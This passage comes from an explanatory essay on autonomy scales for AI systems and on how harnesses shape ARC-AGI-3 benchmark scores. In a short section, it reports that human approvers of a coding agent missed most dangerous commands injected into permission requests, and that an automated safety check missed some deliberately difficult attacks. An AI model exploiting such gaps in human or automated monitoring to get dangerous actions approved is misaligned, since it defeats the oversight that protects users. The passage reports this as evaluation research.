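Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

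Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when users kept control of execution. Prompts from users who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. So a long run without intervention can result from a precise instruction, which is a form of human specification.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) shows that some approvals provide little supervision. Users accepted 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

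Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

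The testers were working on a study rather than their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping. Still, these factors don't easily explain such a large difference, and the decline over a session is consistent with ordinary fatigue.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It allows safe actions, blocks risky ones, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the deliberately difficult attacks in a test by the safety company Apollo Research.

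This development is a problem for scales that measure only human supervision. When a user switches from manual approval to auto mode, the agent moves up Feng and colleagues' levels because the person does less. But another program now reviews the agent's actions, and in the experiment it reviewed them better than people did. Gipiškis and colleagues account for this by recording who or what supervises a system (people, weaker AI systems or rule-based programs) separately from how much it is supervised.

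### The dispute over single ladders

Critics of autonomy levels argue that no single number can describe a system that does several things at once. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy because a system can perform some functions alone while people control others, and the division can change during a mission. For example, no single level would describe a drone that flies itself to an area, lets an operator choose what to photograph, and returns by itself if it loses its radio link. The board wanted designers to decide explicitly how to divide each function between people and machines.

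Anthropic's figures on decisions support the board's argument. In a typical Claude Code session, the user leads the planning and the agent leads the execution, so the session has no single level. People reject 3% of action requests and 39% of plans, which also suggests that they supervise some functions much more closely than others.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that the usual scale of autonomy levels for coding agents mixes how much a person lets one agent do alone with how many agents that person can coordinate. Osmani gives each its own axis, called agency and orchestration. A single agent that works all night towards a goal is high on agency and low on orchestration, while twenty agents that each suggest small changes and wait for a decision are the reverse.

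The number of agents affects how well someone can supervise each one. If each agent requests ten approvals an hour, twenty agents request 200, or one every 18 seconds. Each of the twenty is formally under the same supervision as a single agent would be, but the user has much less time for each decision. Osmani presents six levels in a single sequence, with coordination of several agents starting near the top. This order matches how many programmers have progressed, but a system of twenty agents that all need approval doesn't clearly fit any level.

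Defenders of simple levels can answer that the levels are meant to assign responsibility, not to describe everything a system does. The version of the driving standard shared with ISO, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines each level by the roles the design expects people and systems to play, not by how well they play them. A driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 system is still the driver. This rule is valuable because it settles people's duties before an accident. If the level depended on behaviour, a driver could escape responsibility by being inattentive. The levels are also mutually exclusive, so a feature can't have two conflicting sets of duties.

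Levels of supervision can also guide regulation. Markey's report argues that a car with nobody inside needs stricter rules for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. A regulator could apply this distinction without studying every function of the car.

The defence is strongest where moving up a level clearly changes someone's duties, as the step from Level 3 to Level 4 does. It is weaker when responsibility is divided, as in the Austin incident. The level implies that the system was driving, but it doesn't account for the operator who supplied the incorrect information. Assigning people a duty also doesn't mean they can perform it. A rule that made coding agents' users responsible for every command they approved would be clear, but the experiment suggests that most users would miss the dangerous commands.

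A reasonable compromise is to keep the levels but assign one to each function under stated conditions, as the SAE standard already does for driving features. For the shop's database agent, the user could be an observer when the agent edits scripts, a consultant when it decides which customers to keep, and an approver when it deletes anything. The classification then takes a few lines instead of one number, but it still shows who is responsible for what.

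### "Varying levels of autonomy" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not list those levels. Its introductory text explains only that such systems have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention.

The phrase therefore sets a minimum requirement. A system that needs a person to perform every step falls outside the definition, while a spam filter and a driverless taxi can both meet it. The Act also requires that a system be able to infer outputs from inputs, which excludes many simple automatic devices.

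The rules for high-risk systems require human oversight in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. They don't define levels of autonomy, so the people applying them have to judge how much autonomy a system has. Leaving the levels undefined avoids tying the law to a scale that may go out of date, but two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

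### Where the four systems belong

Only the driverless taxi has an SAE level. The other scales can be stretched to cover all four systems, although Feng and colleagues designed theirs for agents:

| System | ISO degree | Person's role |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Full automation during a game | Observer |
| TabPFN | Assistance | Operator |
| Driverless taxi | High automation | Consultant (remote agent) |
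| Coding agent | Partial to full automation | Any of the five |

AlphaZero ranks highest because it plays a whole game without help, even though its task is very narrow. TabPFN adapts to each table but ranks lowest because it only returns predictions, and a person decides what to do with them.

The taxi's classification depends on who counts as its user. A remote worker who advises it is a consultant, while a passenger is at most an observer. A ride completed without using any advice meets the ISO description of full automation. The fleet's usual degree of automation therefore depends on how often rides use advice, and Waymo hasn't published those figures.

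The coding agent has no fixed level of supervision, because its user can change its permissions in seconds. None of the four systems reaches the top ISO degree. The coding agent comes closest, since it can choose many of its intermediate goals, but a person still supplies the overall goal and decides which files and tools it can use.

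## ARC-AGI-3: scores with and without a specially built harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games without instructions. It tests how well a system handles tasks nobody prepared it for, whereas scales of supervision describe what people do while a system runs. The test is based on a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Scores depend heavily on the harness software, so testers have to decide which parts of it belong to the system and which are human help.

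### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the tasks. Skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough knowledge or data. For example, a program that looks up exam questions in a list of answers gets full marks, but fails when the questions change.

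Chollet is most interested in generalisation to situations that the developer did not foresee. A chess program constantly meets positions that are new to it, but its developer built it to handle chess positions. If the rules changed so that bishops could jump over other pieces, the situation would be new to both the program and its developer.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the measure in words as the speed of acquiring a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. Chollet also gives more credit for tasks that require more generalisation. In simplified form, each task contributes

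skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, so skill is 1 for both. The difficulty is 60, and the other amounts are in the same invented units:

| Program | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 60 / 30 = 2 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 60 / 120 = 0.5 |
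| B, with strategy hints from its developers | 90 | 30 | 60 / 120 = 0.5 |

A is more intelligent than B because it needed less practice. The hints save B a lot of practice without raising its score, because they replace experience with the developers' knowledge.

Nobody can calculate the full measure because, like the Legg-Hutter score, it relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions the definition, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it.

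### From grid puzzles to games

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same type. The official test puzzles for both were private, but this turned out to be weak protection, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, millions of times over.

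The organisation that runs the tests suspects that this happened, by accident or on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colour code that the puzzles use. This suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training, though not that it had seen the private puzzles.

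ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

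The designers tried to limit the useful prior knowledge to what nearly everyone has, such as knowing that objects persist and can collide. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

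ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### How the scoring works

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

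The score for each level compares the system's actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. In official tests, a run also ends if the system takes five times as many actions as the baseline on a level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

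Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, for a total of 21. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two and fails the last. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 = 39%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 15/21 here, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The total score is the average over all games.

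### The original rule on harnesses

At the launch, ARC Prize decided to test every model with the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt said that the model was playing a game and should try to win. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into building a system for the test.

The organisers released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on those games can mean. Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme example, a harness that lets a model search its past moves with Python code. They developed it with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

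The Duke result suggests that the model could perceive the games well enough, since it earned a nearly perfect score with the right strategy. It also suggests that success on one game was poor evidence of success on the next, so a high score with a harness could depend on how well the harness happened to suit the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. All the scores below are official ones for the semi-private games:

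| Model | Released | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before the March launch | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

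Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a slightly lower score, 79%, on the standard harness. The article's 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness used for each score. That figure probably comes from the adapted harness, because *Results* gives the adapted-harness scores for OpenAI's and Google's models.

The models' ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by 2 on the adapted one. Most of the gap between Astra's 100% on the adapted harness and Fable's 81.2% on the standard one is due to the difference in harnesses.

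### What the adapted harness changed

OpenAI described the main differences in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's models reason privately before they answer. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

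With the standard harness, if a model works out on move 40 that pushing a blue block opens a door, it has to put this in its notes or work it out again on move 41. OpenAI changed two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

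The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the easier public games. On the standard harness, Sol's score on the hidden games was 58% of its score on the public ones. If the same proportion held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the hidden games, below Opus 5's score.

Chollet replied, The Decoder also reports, that harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format remained off limits. He accepted general settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which applies the developer's own methods of retaining reasoning and shortening long conversations.

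### What explains the 30-point gap

The 29.7-point gap comes mainly from how the harness handles the model's earlier work. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same weights and played the same games in both tests, so a better model or easier games can't explain the gap. Some of it could be chance variation between runs, but a similar gap appeared for every model that ARC Prize tested both ways.

ARC Prize published more detail for GPT-6 Astra, including scores for different amounts of reasoning:

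| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better with the adapted harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Remembering earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the adapted harness and $26,100 with the standard one.

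Oddly, the model's standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, which could have other causes.

Nobody has published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra with retained reasoning but no compaction, or the reverse, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because systems with different weaknesses can get similar scores. A system that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%, and so would one that matched the baseline on the first five levels of every six-level game but always failed the last and hardest one.

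According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no strategies for the games, so the gap doesn't measure human solutions hidden in the harness. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in its own products. The standard harness removes something the model normally relies on, so part of the gap reflects how well a model performs without it.

The harness let GPT-6 Astra use abilities it already had, so The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. With nearly the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones.

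Both of Astra's scores could also include help that rules on harnesses can't be used to detect. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and the model would then do better with either harness. Chollet's measure would include this training in the experience it divides by, but the test counts only the actions a system takes in the games.

### The case for excluding harnesses

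A harness can contain the solution to a problem that the system is supposed to solve for itself. Hiding the games doesn't fully prevent this, because people can still build in a good general strategy. For example, they might work out that a model does best when it writes the rules as a program, tests them and then plans. If they build this into the harness, the model no longer has to discover it.

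Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness of this type, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's mechanism as a program and check the program's predictions against what happens. In July, it scored 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without any change to their weights.

The scoring method also helped raise the score. Whenever Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game with Fable 5 and kept the higher score. This raises the average even if Fable 5 is no better than Opus 4.8. For example, a model that is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game averages 75, but rerunning the game after each 60 and keeping the higher score raises the average to 82.5.

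Competition entries show how much work can go into a specialised system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder compressed the model, changed how the software stored its memory and, for part of the run, used weights trained by reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to many such choices, not to any one of them. The competition uses different hidden games, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 70.3%. People also did much more to prepare the small model for this test than they did for Astra, so its score isn't evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

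The standard harness also makes models easier to compare because they all run under the same conditions. The adapters give each model different software, and Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue". He considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

### The case for including them

Every test of a language model uses some harness. Even in the official test, which ARC Prize's paper describes as having none, people wrote the prompt and decided what the model could carry from one move to the next. These decisions affected the scores as much as the adapter did. The standard harness is simple and the same for every model, but it favors models that write good notes.

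The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to move into models in the same way. If so, a rule that excludes harnesses would count an idea as human help until it was built into a model, and then as part of the model's intelligence.

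Burnell and colleagues' argument for testing the whole product also applies here. People playing the games remember their earlier thoughts, so letting an AI system keep its earlier reasoning seems a fairly modest allowance.

These arguments are convincing for general features such as memory, but they don't justify including a harness designed around the games. Chollet's distinction is therefore sensible, though some cases are hard to classify. A tool for running code is general, but its developers may have chosen it because they knew it would help with this test.

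### Harnesses that models write

If a model writes its own tools during a game, the tools can't contain a person's solution to that game. There is now some evidence that models can write such tools. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. The model made a different set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the game.

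Even without code, the model built part of what a specially built harness would provide. On the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes and used it to record the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the remaining steps of a plan.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger difference. Using the company's general-purpose agent software, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its official 30.16%, and wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. However, the company has a commercial interest in showing that such software matters, and 25 is the number of public games, which are easier than the hidden ones used for the official score. The result shows that Opus 5 could do far more than its official score suggested, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to the hidden games.

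Frieder's agents also keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and they learn during a game only through these files and the text in their input. In all these cases, the models wrote tools for particular games, which is a form of self-configuration, but people built the outer harness and decided that the models could run code or save files.

In a fairer test, the model would write its own harness using only the public games. The testers would then allow no further changes to it and run it on the hidden games, alongside one that people wrote under the same conditions. If the two did equally well, there would be little reason to treat the harness as human help.

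### Better than people at the games

With the adapted harness at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This beats the test by the standard ARC Prize set in March. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas the designers had expected AI systems to need many more actions even when they succeeded.

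The adapted run was less efficient with money than the human testers. ARC Prize paid testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The adapted run cost about $17,300, or $315 per game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once. Costs are falling quickly, but action efficiency doesn't measure them.

OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major advance but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus was impressed that the model builds explicit descriptions of how a game works, but thought it was unknown how robust this ability is.

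Experience with the next version somewhat supports that caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants. The same model scored 100% on games in which it had to infer the goal. Inferring the goal of a game with a definite win condition evidently differs from understanding a vague request. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

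### The four systems

Of the four systems, only the coding agent can sensibly attempt ARC-AGI-3. TabPFN accepts only tables, and the taxi's software only drives. AlphaZero is superhuman at Go, but it can't start because its search needs the rules of the game, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide. MuZero doesn't need to be given the rules, but its main Atari results took years of play per game, far more than an official ARC-AGI-3 run allows.

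The coding agent's result would depend on its harness. Programmers normally use agents that retain their reasoning, summarise long sessions and write their own scripts, so the adapted scores are a better guide to what these agents can do in practice. The standard scores are more useful for measuring how well a model copes when it must decide for itself what to remember.
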